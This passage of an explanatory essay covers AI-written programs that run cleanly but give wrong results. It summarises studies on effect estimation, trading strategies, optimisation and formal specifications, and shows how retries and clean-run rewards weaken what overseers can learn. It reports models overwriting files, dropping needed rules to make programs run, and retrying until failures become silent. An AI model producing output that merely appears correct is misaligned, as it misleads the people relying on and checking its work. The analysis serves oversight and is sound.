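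Of these 70 programs, 61 met the specification only under an assumption that was false on the test machines. Five, for example, created the right directory but assigned it to a user who didn't exist. A single task, "Copy the file /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt", accounts for 49 of the 70. The models again copied the file from the administrator's computer, which would have worked if the same file had been there. Excluding that task, 277 of 298 accepted programs, or 93%, were correct. A user who wanted the file copied from the administrator's computer might have judged those 49 programs correct and the specification wrong.

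Seven other programs did too much. Some were supposed to create a file only if it did not already exist, but they wrote the file in every case, destroying whatever was there. The specification covered only the case where the file was missing, because a human reader would assume that an existing file should be left alone.

Astrogator can list the assumptions a program relies on, such as the existence of a certain user, although in this experiment nobody reviewed the lists before the verifier accepted a program. Reading such a list would take an overseer much less time and expertise than reading the program. So formal methods can shorten the informal step considerably, but Councilman and colleagues don't think they can eliminate it. They write that the problem itself, rather than their design, requires the user to check the specification, because nobody else knows what she intended.

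### Right answers from wrong programs

Suppose a colleague of the manager has correctly worked out by hand that the average recorded wait for March referrals is 20 days, and the program prints 20.0. This match is far better evidence than a clean run alone, but the program could still be wrong. If the original program used `median()` instead of `mean()`, it would still print 20.0, because the middle value of 10, 20 and 30 is also 20. If C had waited 60 days instead of 30, the average would have been 30, but the program with `median()` would still have printed 20.0.

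*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule that meets a set of rules. A language model turns a description of the problem into equations and then into code, and a program called a solver finds the best solution. Researchers usually judge the result by whether the best value, such as the lowest cost, matches a reference answer.

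A program's answer can match the correct one even when the program is wrong. Suppose a clinic needs 20-seat minibuses for 40 patients, and the program omits the requirement that the number of buses be whole. It correctly answers 2, but for 50 patients it would answer 2.5. A program can also omit a rule that makes no difference to the case at hand, such as a limit on drivers' hours that no driver would have exceeded.

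Specialists in optimization read the equations and code in 6,292 answers from 13 language models to 484 problems and compared them with the problem descriptions. Of the 4,788 answers with the right value, 580, or about 12%, had a mistake in the formulation or the code. The share ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model trained for this kind of work.

An overseer who judged by the final value alone would also have picked the wrong model. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B, another specialized model, matched the reference value most often, in 90.3% of cases, but the specialists judged only 71.9% of its answers fully correct. Kimi-K2.5 matched in 88.6% of cases, and they judged 85.1% of its answers fully correct.

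These rates shouldn't be applied to the best current systems. Li and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models because they would have made too few mistakes on these problems to study. The researchers expect such models to make the same kinds of mistake on harder problems, but checking enough of those by hand would have been very expensive.

If the number is right, a mistake of this kind does no harm until the manager reuses the program on another file.

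### More than one defensible analysis

So far, each manager has known what she wanted, even if she had not said so. But often a manager has never thought about patients like D, so she has no intention for the program to match. When someone shows her the blank cell, she has to decide what she wants, and a sensible colleague might decide differently.

Researchers are often in this position. In a project published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same data on football players and referees, and asked them whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams gave their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference,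 and nine did not.

The teams all had the same data, so their results differed because of how they analysed it. They disagreed about which statistical method to use and which other facts to take into account, such as a player's position or league. Together they used 21 combinations of these facts. Some choices were probably better than others, but a competent analyst could defend most of them, and no interpreter would have raised an error over any of them.

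An overseer who receives one clean result from an assistant is like someone who has heard from only one of the 29 teams. She doesn't know whether another reasonable analysis would have given 0.89 or 2.93. She can ask the assistant for several analyses and compare them, which now takes little enough effort to be worth doing when the answer matters. But the spread may be too narrow, because language models can share habits that people with different training would not. In the Ansible example, all six models read an ambiguous sentence the same way.

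### A spreadsheet and a debate about debt

One well-known calculation that ran cleanly but gave a wrong result involved no AI. In 2010, the prominent economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published average growth rates for 20 advanced economies since the Second World War, grouped by level of government debt. They reported an average growth rate of −0.1% in years when public debt was above 90% of national income. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the work when they argued for spending cuts.

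Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the figure for a class and couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet. He found that a formula averaged rows 30 to 44, but the countries continued to row 49, so it left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Excel had given no error message because a formula that averages 15 cells is as valid as one that averages 20.

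In 2013, Herndon and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published a recalculation that put average growth in high-debt years at 2.2%. By their account, the famous slip with the rows had lowered the average by only about 0.3 percentage points. Much of the remaining difference came from years of data that the original calculation left out for some countries, including several in which New Zealand had high debt and grew quickly.

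The rest came from the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged growth over each country's high-debt years, then averaged the results across countries. Britain had 19 such years, with average growth of 2.4%. New Zealand had one in their calculation, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. The two countries counted equally. Herndon, Ash and Pollin instead gave every year the same weight.

Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong. They said that the data for the missing years had not been ready when they wrote the paper, and they defended the weighting, arguing that without it a country with a long spell of high debt would dominate the result. Both methods have merits, and a spreadsheet will calculate either one without an error. But neither average shows whether high debt causes slow growth, which is what most of the politicians wanted to know. Slow growth can also cause high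 debt, because a government collects less tax when the economy shrinks, and the spreadsheet would show the same pattern either way.

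## How often is a program that runs cleanly wrong?

The manager can't tell from her own run whether 20.0 is the average she wants, but researchers can measure how often AI-written programs are wrong. They give a model tasks for which they already have a reference result, an output or behaviour they treat as correct, and check whether its programs match it. A program that runs cleanly but gives a wrong result is a silent failure.

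An overseer should check what each figure in these studies is a percentage of before using it. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 run cleanly, and 60 of those are correct. The execution rate, or the share of programs that run cleanly, is 80%. The 20 programs that run cleanly but are wrong are silent failures. They make up 20% of all the programs but 25% of those that ran cleanly. An overseer whose program has run cleanly needs the 25% figure, because she already knows that her program didn't crash.

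### Programs that estimate an effect

Economists often want to know what effect something had, such as whether a training scheme raised wages. One standard method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in pay among people who joined the scheme with the change among people who didn't. If weekly pay rose by $50 in the first group and $30 in the second, the estimated effect is $20. A program that wrongly reports $50 would also run cleanly.

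In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can write such analyses. They made 100 artificial datasets, each suited to one of four methods of this kind. Seven models received the research question, a description of the data and a preview of the file, and had one attempt to write a program in R, a language for statistics. The reference result was the estimate from a standard method run on the same dataset. A program counted as correct if its estimate was within 50% of the reference, so in the training example anything from $10 to $30 would pass.

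Of the 700 programs, 426 ran cleanly, and 66 of those (15.5%) failed the comparison. In 40 cases, the estimate was too far from the reference. In the other 26, the scoring system could not extract an estimate from the output. An overseer might notice a missing estimate, so the 40 wrong estimates are more worrying. They make up 10% of the 400 estimates that the scoring system could extract from clean runs.

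A 50% margin is generous. With a 10% margin, 116 of the 426 programs fail, or 27.2%. With a 100% margin, which accepts anything from zero to twice the reference, 60 still fail. If 26 of these produced no estimate, the other 34 produced an estimate that had the wrong sign or was more than twice the size of the reference.

More than half of the silent failures came from one model, an older version of Kimi. Of its 45 programs that ran, only 10 (22.2%) were correct. Without Kimi, the share of clean runs that were wrong falls from 15.5% to 8.1%. Only 51 of Claude Sonnet 4's programs ran, but 50 of those (98.0%) were correct, so nearly all its failures were visible.

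The execution rate was still a good guide to which models were better overall. Seven models make 21 pairs, and in 19 of them the model whose programs ran more often also got more tasks right. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, is the number of agreeing pairs minus disagreeing pairs, divided by the total: (19 − 2) / 21, or 0.81. Some of this agreement is automatic, because a program must run before it can be correct. The execution rate is a worse guide to whether a particular clean run is correct. GPT-4o's programs ran much more often than Sonnet 4's (78 against 51), but about 20% of its clean runs were wrong, compared with 2% of Sonnet's.

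Zhang and colleagues also reran all 700 programs. The same 426 ran cleanly, and 425 of them gave the same result as before, so rerunning them did not show which ones were wrong.

The 15.5% depends heavily on the scoring, which the researchers revised after the models had written most of the programs. Under earlier versions, the share was 56.1% and then 33.1%. At first, they compared each estimate with the effect they had built into the artificial data. But chance variation can move even a correct estimate away from that effect, and the standard method missed it by 10% or more in 58 of the 100 datasets. The later comparison is fairer, but it still relies on a language model to find the estimate in each program's output. When a person checked 44 outputs, the pass or fail result was the same for 39.

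### Was the plan wrong, or the program?

A wrong estimate can come from a bad choice of method or from a mistake in carrying it out. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these in a second experiment with nine models. Before seeing any data, each model read a description of a real economics paper and wrote down a design, including what to compare, which variables to use and what to assume. It then wrote a program to carry out its design on artificial data structured like the paper's. Finally, it wrote another program using a reference design instead.

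There were 23 papers, with 20 versions of the data for each. The standard was stricter because the program had to get both the estimate and its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, close to the reference values. The models met this standard in 15.0% of cases with their own designs and in 51.5% with the reference design.

Choosing the design was clearly a large part of the problem, though the reference version also specified practical details, such as how to calculate the standard error. The 48.5% that still failed include programs that crashed, so not all of them were silent failures. In the 66 cases where both of a model's programs ran, the success rate rose from 35.9% to 98.5% with the reference version, though those cases are probably easier than average.

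The size of the improvement is uncertain. Claude models had helped build the reference designs, and the two Claude models in the experiment did best with them. Without those two, success rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. The researchers then tried six new papers, and success rose from 6.1% to 24.1%. On the two papers where the researchers had fixed every detail in advance, only the Claude models improved. The Claude models may be stronger, or they may share tendencies with the models that helped build the references.

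### Understanding the request but getting the program wrong

Programs that trade on a market have to remember what they did earlier, which gives them more ways to go wrong. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) assembled trading programs at random from standard parts, such as a signal to buy and a rule for selling after a loss. A language model turned each program into a message in traders' slang, and the model under test had to write a program from that message. Both programs then ran on the same two years of bitcoin prices, in 15-minute steps.

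The test compared what the two programs did at each step, not how much money they made. It left out steps at which neither program held or wanted to hold a position, because otherwise a program that rarely traded would match most of the time. If the two programs differed at more than 10% of the remaining steps, the new one counted as a silent failure.

The strongest model tested was Claude Opus 5.5, a current frontier model. It attempted 200 tasks, and all its programs ran. Of those programs, 115 (57.5%) did exactly what the original did, another 30 came within the 10% margin, and the other 55 (27.5%) were silent failures. GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper model, attempted the same tasks. 189 of its programs ran, and 142 of those (75%) were silent failures.

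A weak model can have a low rate of silent failure if most of its programs crash. On the full set of 800 tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the smallest model, failed silently on 37.2%, while Claude Haiku failed silently on 80.6%. But only 37.4% of Qwen's programs ran, so nearly every one that ran was wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models had misunderstood the messages by giving the four cheaper models a menu of the standard parts and asking which ones each message described. Opus 5.5 did not take this test. Three of the four models got about 94% of the details right. But of the 1,767 programs that ran after the model had identified every detail correctly, 79.2% were silent failures. So an assistant that can accurately repeat a request back to an overseer may still write a program that does something else.

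Some small coding mistakes had large effects. One strategy buys when the price rises above its highest level over a recent period. Some programs included the current price in that period, so they never bought on that signal, because a price can't be higher than a maximum that includes it.

Other programs misplaced the stop, the price at which a strategy sells to limit its loss. If the stop should be 5% below the purchase price, a trader who buys at $100 sells when the price falls to $95. But if the program recalculates the stop from the latest price at every step, the stop moves down with the market. The price can then fall to $50 without triggering a sale, as long as it never falls by 5% in one step.

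The 10% margin is a convention. GPT-5.4-mini fails silently on 65.5% of the 800 tasks with a 20% margin and on 84.0% with a 1% margin. Many of the differences were large enough to matter. For half of its programs that ran, the total return differed from the original's by at least 4.4% of the starting money.

An ambiguous message can also cause a mismatch, and Wang and colleagues could not rule this out in every case. Opus 5.5 may also have had an advantage because it helped write the standard parts and the conventions that all programs had to follow.

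### Correct solutions to the wrong problem

The largest gap between running and being correct comes from optimization problems, which the model's program hands to a solver. In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 190 problems about a retailer deciding how much of each product to order and when. The retailer has limited storage, some products expire, and deliveries take time. To count as correct, a program's answer had to be within 0.01% of the lowest possible cost according to the researchers' own equations.

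Of DeepSeek-V3.2's 190 programs, 173 (91.1%) gave a feasible solution, but only one (0.5%) gave a correct one. Claude Opus 4.6 produced fewer feasible solutions (137) but more correct ones (43).

"Feasible" means that the solution obeys every rule in the program, but it may break rules that the program left out. If the program omits the rule that yoghurt expires, the solver can plan to sell two-month-old yoghurt, and it will report that plan as optimal. Leaving out a rule can even make a clean run more likely, because the solver has fewer conditions to satisfy.

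The strict margin explains only a little of the gap. When Lian and colleagues allowed a difference of 1%, DeepSeek's score rose to 3.7% and Claude's to 26.8%. Some failures may still reflect different conventions. For example, the reference equations include a storage cost only for stock that will last beyond the current period, while the models' equations often also include one for stock that is about to expire.

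Lian and colleagues also designed a test that can find missing rules without a reference result. Suppose the retailer's storeroom holds 1,000 boxes, and the program finds a lowest cost of $5,000. The test divides the storeroom's capacity by 1,000, leaving room for one box, and runs the program again. If the program accounts for storage, the cost should change a great deal, or the solver should report that no plan is possible. If the answer is still $5,000, the program probably has no rule about storage.

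The test measures the change as a share of the original answer:

```text
change = |new cost − old cost| / |old cost|
```

If the change is below 5%, the test treats the rule as missing and prompts the model to repair the program. If the change is above 30%, or if no plan is possible, the test treats the rule as present. Anything in between counts as uncertain and does not lead to a repair. The same method works for costs. If the program includes delivery charges, cutting them to a thousandth should reduce the total. Cutting a small charge might change the total by less than 5% even when the program includes it, so the test can wrongly treat the charge as missing.

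Like the metamorphic tests of the clinic's program, this test doesn't require a known correct answer. But the model that wrote the program also lists the rules to test, working from the problem description. If it overlooked a rule when writing the program, it may overlook it again. The test also misses a rule that the program includes with the wrong number. A program that limits the storeroom to 10,000 boxes instead of 1,000 will still respond when the test shrinks the limit.

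The researchers combined the test with two other measures. They asked the model to write out the mathematics before the code, and they sent it details of any crash or infeasible result so that it could try again. The results on the retail problems were:

- Claude Opus 4.6 went from 72.1% feasible and 22.6% correct to 100.0% feasible and 31.1% correct.
- DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 91.1% feasible and 0.5% correct to 97.4% feasible and 5.8% correct.

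After the repairs, Claude solved more problems but also had more silent failures. At least 94 of its 137 feasible answers (69%) were wrong before the repairs, and 131 of 190 (69%) were wrong afterwards. The repairs turned many visible failures into clean runs, but most of the new clean runs were wrong too.

The perturbation test itself added no strictly correct answers on the retail problems, where most mistakes affected the structure of the whole program. On MAMO-ComplexLP, a set of shorter problems whose rules are easier to separate, it raised Claude's score from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 programs and breaking two.

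### Which mistakes cause an error message?

Whether a mistake shows up as a crash depends partly on the programming language. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked four models to translate problems from English into three formal languages that solvers can read: SMT-LIB for logic puzzles, PDDL for planning problems, and MiniZinc for problems such as finding a timetable that meets a set of conditions.

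Nearly all the wrong translations in SMT-LIB and PDDL ran cleanly, but most of those in MiniZinc failed to run. A repair test confirmed the difference. Having the models repair only translations that had failed with an error raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points in MiniZinc but made no real difference in the other two languages, which had produced few errors to repair.

A model can mistranslate a logic puzzle into code that still runs cleanly. Suppose every referral is either urgent or routine but not both, and the question is whether a certain urgent referral is routine. The correct answer is "false". If the model leaves out "but not both" when translating the puzzle, the solver can't rule out that the referral is both, so it returns "uncertain". It reports no error because the translation is still valid logic.

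Asking the model again may not expose such a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 77.2% of 500 hard logic puzzles correctly, but when Vaccarino and colleagues had it translate each puzzle three times, the three results differed on only seven. Different models can also give the same wrong answer. In an early trial by Zhang and colleagues, models from two companies both gave an estimate of 5.075 when the reference value was 1.428.

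Fixed checks on the text of the translation worked better. One compares the number of objects the English description mentions with the number the translation declares. Another looks for places where the translation allows fractions of things that come in whole units, such as buses. The system asked for a repair only when a check found a problem, and kept the new version only if the checks then found fewer problems. On average, this raised accuracy by 12.9 points over the first attempts and spoiled 1.3% of the translations that had been correct. When the models reviewed and rewrote their own work instead, they spoiled 11.8%. However, the checks may find nothing wrong with a translation that leaves out a rule and still runs.

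A model's familiarity with a language matters too. Particle physicists use the language FORM to handle very long algebraic expressions, and models have few examples of it to learn from. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, gave models 100 open-ended tasks in FORM. Without documentation, none of the general-purpose models tested wrote a program that ran, so all their failures were visible.

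Chargeishvili then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 4,633 examples, most of them FORM programs that had already run. On 44 tasks from a FORM tutorial, 19 of the trained model's programs ran. For 41 of the tasks, FORM could check the answer by subtracting it from the tutorial's and testing whether the difference was zero. The model solved six of these. Some of the 19 programs may have been for the other three tasks, which could not be checked, so between 10 and 13 of the 19 were wrong.

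Two versions of a much larger model, GLM, show that a higher execution rate need not mean more correct answers. Both had part of a FORM guide to read. GLM-5.2 wrote 14 programs that ran and solved nine tasks. GLM-5.3, which adds more training to the same base model, wrote 24 that ran and solved eight. An overseer who judged by execution alone would have thought the newer version much better at FORM.

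### The figures side by side

The table gives the share of clean runs that were wrong, using each study's own threshold.

| Study | Task | What counts as wrong | Model | Ran | Wrong among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Estimating an effect | More than 50% from the reference, or no estimate | Seven models | 426 of 700 | 66 (15.5%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Trading strategies | Differs at more than 10% of active steps | Claude Opus 5.5 | 200 of 200 | 55 (27.5%) |
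| Wang and colleagues | Trading strategies | Same | GPT-5.4-mini | 189 of 200 | 142 (75%) |
| Lian and colleagues | Retail orders | Cost 0.01% or more from the reference | Claude Opus 4.6 | 137 of 190 | At least 94 (69%) |
| Lian and colleagues | Retail orders | Same | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 173 of 190 | At least 172 (99%) |
| Chargeishvili | FORM tutorial | Algebraically different result | Trained Qwen3-8B | 19 of 44 | 10 to 13 (63–68%) |
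| Vaccarino and colleagues | Hard logic puzzles | Wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nearly all of 500 | Up to 23% |

The retail figures are minimums because some of those problems may have no feasible solution, and a program that correctly reports this counts as correct but not as having run.

### Why an average would mean little

Averaging these rates into one figure for AI-written programs would mostly reflect which tasks the researchers chose. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested in two of the studies, was wrong in only six of its 94 clean runs (6%) when it estimated effects, compared with 69% of its clean runs on the retail problems. On the simpler optimization problems in MAMO-ComplexLP, about 25% of its clean runs were wrong, even though the margin there was stricter.

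The thresholds also apply to different quantities. A cost 1% too high counts as wrong in the retail study, while an estimated effect 40% too high counts as correct in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Neither threshold is right for every purpose. A clinic manager might not care whether the average wait is 20 days or 21, but an accountant would care about the same 5% error in the payroll.

Most of the results come from a single attempt at each task. In practice, assistants can usually try again after a crash, so more of their programs eventually run. This could raise or lower the share of clean runs that are wrong, depending on whether repaired programs are wrong more or less often than those that ran the first time.

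Sometimes a program is marked wrong because the reference answer is wrong. Vaccarino and colleagues took 300 planning problems from an existing benchmark and found that in 58 of them the English description did not match the reference answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to get 61 of the 300 wrong, or about 20%. On the 242 problems whose descriptions did match, it got only three wrong, or about 1%.

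Vague instructions can make a model look worse in the same way. On the 100 open-ended FORM tasks, 83.0% of the trained model's programs ran, but on the 89 tasks that allowed a comparison, only 18.0% matched the reference. In one task, the reference multiplies the result by a symbol that isn't in the instructions. Another requires the coefficient of "a specific term" but doesn't identify the term. A program based on a sensible reading of such a task can fail to match the reference, so Chargeishvili treats the 18.0% as a minimum. The tutorial gives a fairer idea of the gap between running and being correct.

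Real requests are often vague too, so removing every ambiguous task would make a benchmark less like ordinary use. But a failure caused by ambiguity calls for a clearer question, and a better programmer might not have avoided it.

These studies also miss some faulty programs. Most judge a program by its output, so they count a faulty one as correct if it happens to give the right value, as did the programs that Li and colleagues found.

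### What the rate depends on

How often a clean run is wrong depends on the model's capability and on how closely the task resembles its training examples. On the same 200 trading tasks, 75% of GPT-5.4-mini's clean runs were wrong, compared with 27.5% of Opus 5.5's. The small model trained on FORM gave the right output on 97.7% of 664 fully specified calculations similar to its training examples, but most of its tutorial programs that ran were wrong.

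The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of rules a program must get right. A typical retail problem has 10 to 30 rules that affect each other, and omitting one can change the lowest cost without causing an error. As a rough illustration, if a model handled each rule correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get every rule right in 77% of programs with five rules (0.95^5), but in only 36% of programs with 20 (0.95^20).

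The choice of language can change the rate even when the model and the problem stay the same. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 problems, such as scheduling bus drivers, and ran each program on many versions of its problem. The models wrote in plain Python, in Python with a solver called OR-Tools, and in MiniZinc with the same solver. An independent checker then tested every solution. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the results were:

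| Language | Returned a solution | Correct | Wrong among solutions returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 78.1% | 63.4% | 18.8% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 78.6% | 70.2% | 10.7% |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 56.5% | 52.2% | 7.6% |

MiniZinc produced the fewest correct solutions overall, but the solutions it did return were the most likely to be correct. A plain Python program can return whatever its author's method produces, while a solver returns only solutions that meet the conditions in the program. MiniZinc also checks that the program is well formed before the solver starts. An overseer who can tolerate more failures to get fewer wrong answers might therefore prefer MiniZinc, while one who can check every answer might prefer Python with OR-Tools.

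Even with a solver, the model has to describe the right problem. Wang, Song and colleagues examined 750 wrong solutions from the Python programs that used OR-Tools and traced all of them to a mistranslation of the problem. In 38%, the model had dropped one or two conditions from a long description. In 16%, it had recognized a familiar problem and solved that one instead. In one task, a buyer had to collect a list of goods but didn't need to visit every market, and the model wrote a program that visited them all.

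When the researchers also asked for a fast program, DeepSeek-V3.2's share of wrong solutions in Python with OR-Tools doubled from 16% to 32%. The model had added shortcuts, such as limits on the answer that it had not shown to be valid. The two stronger models' results changed much less.

None of these studies tests anything as simple as the clinic's five lines. The manager's program has few places for a coding mistake, but her question has an ambiguity that benchmark designers would try to remove. She would learn more from a test on her own work than from any of the published rates. She could take 20 past questions whose answers she has already worked out by hand, give them to the assistant, and count how many clean runs are wrong. Twenty correct results would be encouraging, but an assistant whose clean runs are wrong 14% of the time would still pass such a test about once in 20 tries.

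## How much should a clean run raise confidence?

A test on past questions can also show the manager how much a clean run should raise her confidence in a program. Suppose she has 100 of the assistant's old programs and knows the right answer to each question. Sixty of the programs are correct, and all 60 ran cleanly. Of the 40 wrong ones, 30 crashed and 10 ran cleanly. Before she runs a new program of the same kind, she should be 60% confident that it is correct. Of the 70 old programs that ran cleanly, 60 were correct, so if the new one runs cleanly, her confidence should rise to 60/70, or about 86%.

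It is easier to see what the run contributes by using odds, the number of correct programs for each wrong one. The odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5, before the run and 60 to 10, or 6, after it. The run multiplied the odds by four because it eliminated three quarters of the wrong programs and none of the correct ones. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often correct programs run cleanly than wrong ones do:

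```text
likelihood ratio = share of correct programs that run / share of wrong programs that run
odds after the run = odds before the run × likelihood ratio
```

The second line is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If correct programs always run, the first line simplifies to 1 divided by the share of wrong programs that run. Here that share is 10/40, so the ratio is 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, so odds of 6 become 6/7, or about 86%.

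Her final confidence depends on her initial confidence as well as on the ratio. With a ratio of 4, a clean run raises her confidence from 10% to 31%, or from 90% to 97%. With a ratio of 1, her confidence doesn't change.

She can't apply the multiplier again by running the same program twice. When Zhang and colleagues reran their 700 programs, exactly the same ones ran cleanly, so a second clean run had a ratio of 1.

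### The ratio in published results

The studies of silent failures don't report likelihood ratios, but their published counts are enough to calculate them. All the studies count a program that fails to run as wrong, so by definition every correct program ran.

| Task and model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong programs that ran | Likelihood ratio | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating an effect, seven models | 360 | 340 | 66 | 5.2 | 51% → 85% |
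| Constraint problems in MiniZinc, two Claude models | 126 | 220 | 86 | At most 2.6 | 36% → 59% |
| Retail orders, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 189 | At least 172 | About 1.1 | 0.5% → 0.6% |
| Trading strategies, Claude Opus 5.5 | 145 | 55 | 55 | 1 | 72.5% → 72.5% |

The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues, and its ratio of 5.2 is substantial. They also checked whether the text of each answer gave the right direction for the effect, such as a rise in wages rather than a fall. The direction was right in 67.8% of the answers with correct programs and 60.0% of the others, a ratio of only 1.1.

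The ratio of 5.2 depends on what counts as wrong. If an estimate must be within 10% of the reference instead of 50%, the ratio falls to 3.4, and a clean run raises confidence from 44% to 73%. The 340 failures also include 44 responses that contained no program, mostly because Gemini reached its answer length limit. An overseer would notice a missing program without running anything. Excluding these responses lowers the ratio to 4.5 and raises the starting confidence to 55%, but confidence after a clean run is still 85%.

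The ratio also varies widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 50 wrong programs, of which only one ran, so its ratio is 50. That figure is very uncertain, since a second wrong program that ran would have halved it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 12 wrong programs, of which six ran, so its ratio is 2. Kimi's ratio is slightly higher, at 2.6. Yet 94% of the Opus programs that ran cleanly were correct, compared with 22% of Kimi's, because 88% of all Opus programs were correct and only 10% of Kimi's were.

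In the MiniZinc row, which uses counts from Vaccarino and colleagues, 39.1% of the wrong programs ran. The ratio of "at most" 2.6 assumes that every program with the right logic ran, and it would be lower if any had failed to. In the retail problems of Lian and colleagues, nearly all of DeepSeek's wrong programs ran, so a clean run was almost no evidence that DeepSeek had got the problem right.

The last row comes from Wang and colleagues. All 200 programs ran, so an overseer who was 72.5% confident before the run would have no reason to change her estimate afterwards.

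### Better programs and a weaker signal

Opus 5.5 was also by far the best of the five models that attempted those 200 trading tasks:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong programs that ran | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0 | 200 | 66 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4 | 196 | 123 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku | 27 | 173 | 164 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47 | 153 | 142 | 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 145 | 55 | 55 | 1 |

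The worst model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, has the highest ratio. Two thirds of its programs crashed, so a clean run did rule out many wrong ones. But none of its programs was correct, so the odds of a correct program are zero even after they are multiplied by three.

As models stop writing code that crashes, a clean run can become weaker evidence even while the programs get better. An overseer who moves from GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5 should be much more confident in the trading programs she receives, because Opus writes better ones. Clean runs don't justify the added confidence, since both models' programs nearly always run.

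This happens because a run detects only some kinds of mistake. Suppose an assistant's program has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that causes a crash, such as a misspelled column name, and a separate 10% chance of answering the wrong question. The other 85% of programs are correct. A clean run rules out the crash and raises confidence from 85% to 89.5%. But the chance that the program answers the wrong question also rises, from 10% to 10.5%, because out of every 100 programs, 95 run cleanly and ten of those answer the wrong question. If the assistant stops making mistakes that cause crashes, the manager's confidence starts at about 90% and a clean run doesn't raise it.

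For the clinic's five lines, the ratio is probably close to 1. The most likely mistakes are choosing patients by the wrong date or mishandling patient D, and neither causes an error.

### What retries do to the ratio

So far, we have assumed that each program is run only once. An assistant that can see error messages will usually rewrite a program that crashes and try again, and the overseer may see only the version that finally runs.

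In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 19.4% of the wrong programs ran. Suppose the assistant rewrites each wrong program until it runs, up to five attempts in all. Suppose also that each attempt has the same 19.4% chance of running and that none of the rewrites is correct. The chance that all five attempts crash is then 0.806^5, or 34%, so 66% of the wrong programs end up running. The ratio falls from 5.2 to 1/0.66, or 1.5.

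| Attempts allowed | Wrong programs that end up running | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 5.2 | 85% |
| 2 | 35% | 2.9 | 75% |
| 3 | 48% | 2.1 | 69% |
| 5 | 66% | 1.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 88% | 1.1 | 54% |

The number of correct programs is no higher in the last row than in the first. The assistant has only replaced crashes with silent failures, so confidence after a clean run falls almost to the 51% that the overseer started with.

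In this model, the lost information is the number of attempts. A program that runs the first time still deserves 85% confidence, while one that runs only after a crash is certainly wrong. An overseer with the execution service's full log can tell the two apart, but one with only the final program and its output can't.

Real rewrites are sometimes correct, so the model is a worst case. Zhang and colleagues took 100 programs that had failed to run and told the models only that the program had failed and that they could revise it once. They didn't pass on the error message. After one revision, 33 of the 100 gave a correct estimate, but the rate varied greatly by model:

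- GPT-5 corrected 16 of 24.
- o3 corrected 15 of 38.
- Kimi corrected 2 of 38.

The worst case is therefore close to the truth for Kimi but far from it for GPT-5. On the first attempt, 72 of GPT-5's 76 running programs were correct, or 95%. Retrying corrected another 16, bringing the total to 88. If the other eight revisions all ran but were wrong, 88% of its running programs would be correct, and if none ran, 96% would be. Retrying gave GPT-5's user many more correct programs with little or no loss of reliability.

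Retries lower confidence in a clean run when programs that run only after a retry are wrong more often than programs that run the first time. On the retail problems, about 31% of Claude Opus 4.6's programs that ran were correct, whether or not it used the full system that Lian and colleagues built. Without the system, a clean run raised confidence that a program was correct from about 23% to 31%. With it, every program ran, so a clean run did not change confidence.

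That system did more than retry, and Claude's whole gain in correct answers came from writing out the mathematics before the code. Lian and colleagues report the effect of adding the retries separately:

| Model | Ran, without and with retries | Correct, without and with retries | Correct among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 178 → 189 | 59 → 59 | 33% → 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 101 → 185 | 7 → 11 | 7% → 6% |

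Retries got 84 more of DeepSeek's programs to run but added only four correct answers, and its likelihood ratio fell from about 1.9 to almost exactly 1. If a program's rules contradicted each other, the solver identified the smallest set of conflicting rules, and the model received their names before retrying. This helps remove the contradiction, but the model can do so by dropping a rule that the retailer needs.

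### Clean runs as a reward or a filter

Developers can also use clean runs to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and receives a score, called the reward, for each attempt. Training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored high. Running a program is an easy way to produce a score because nobody has to know the right answer.

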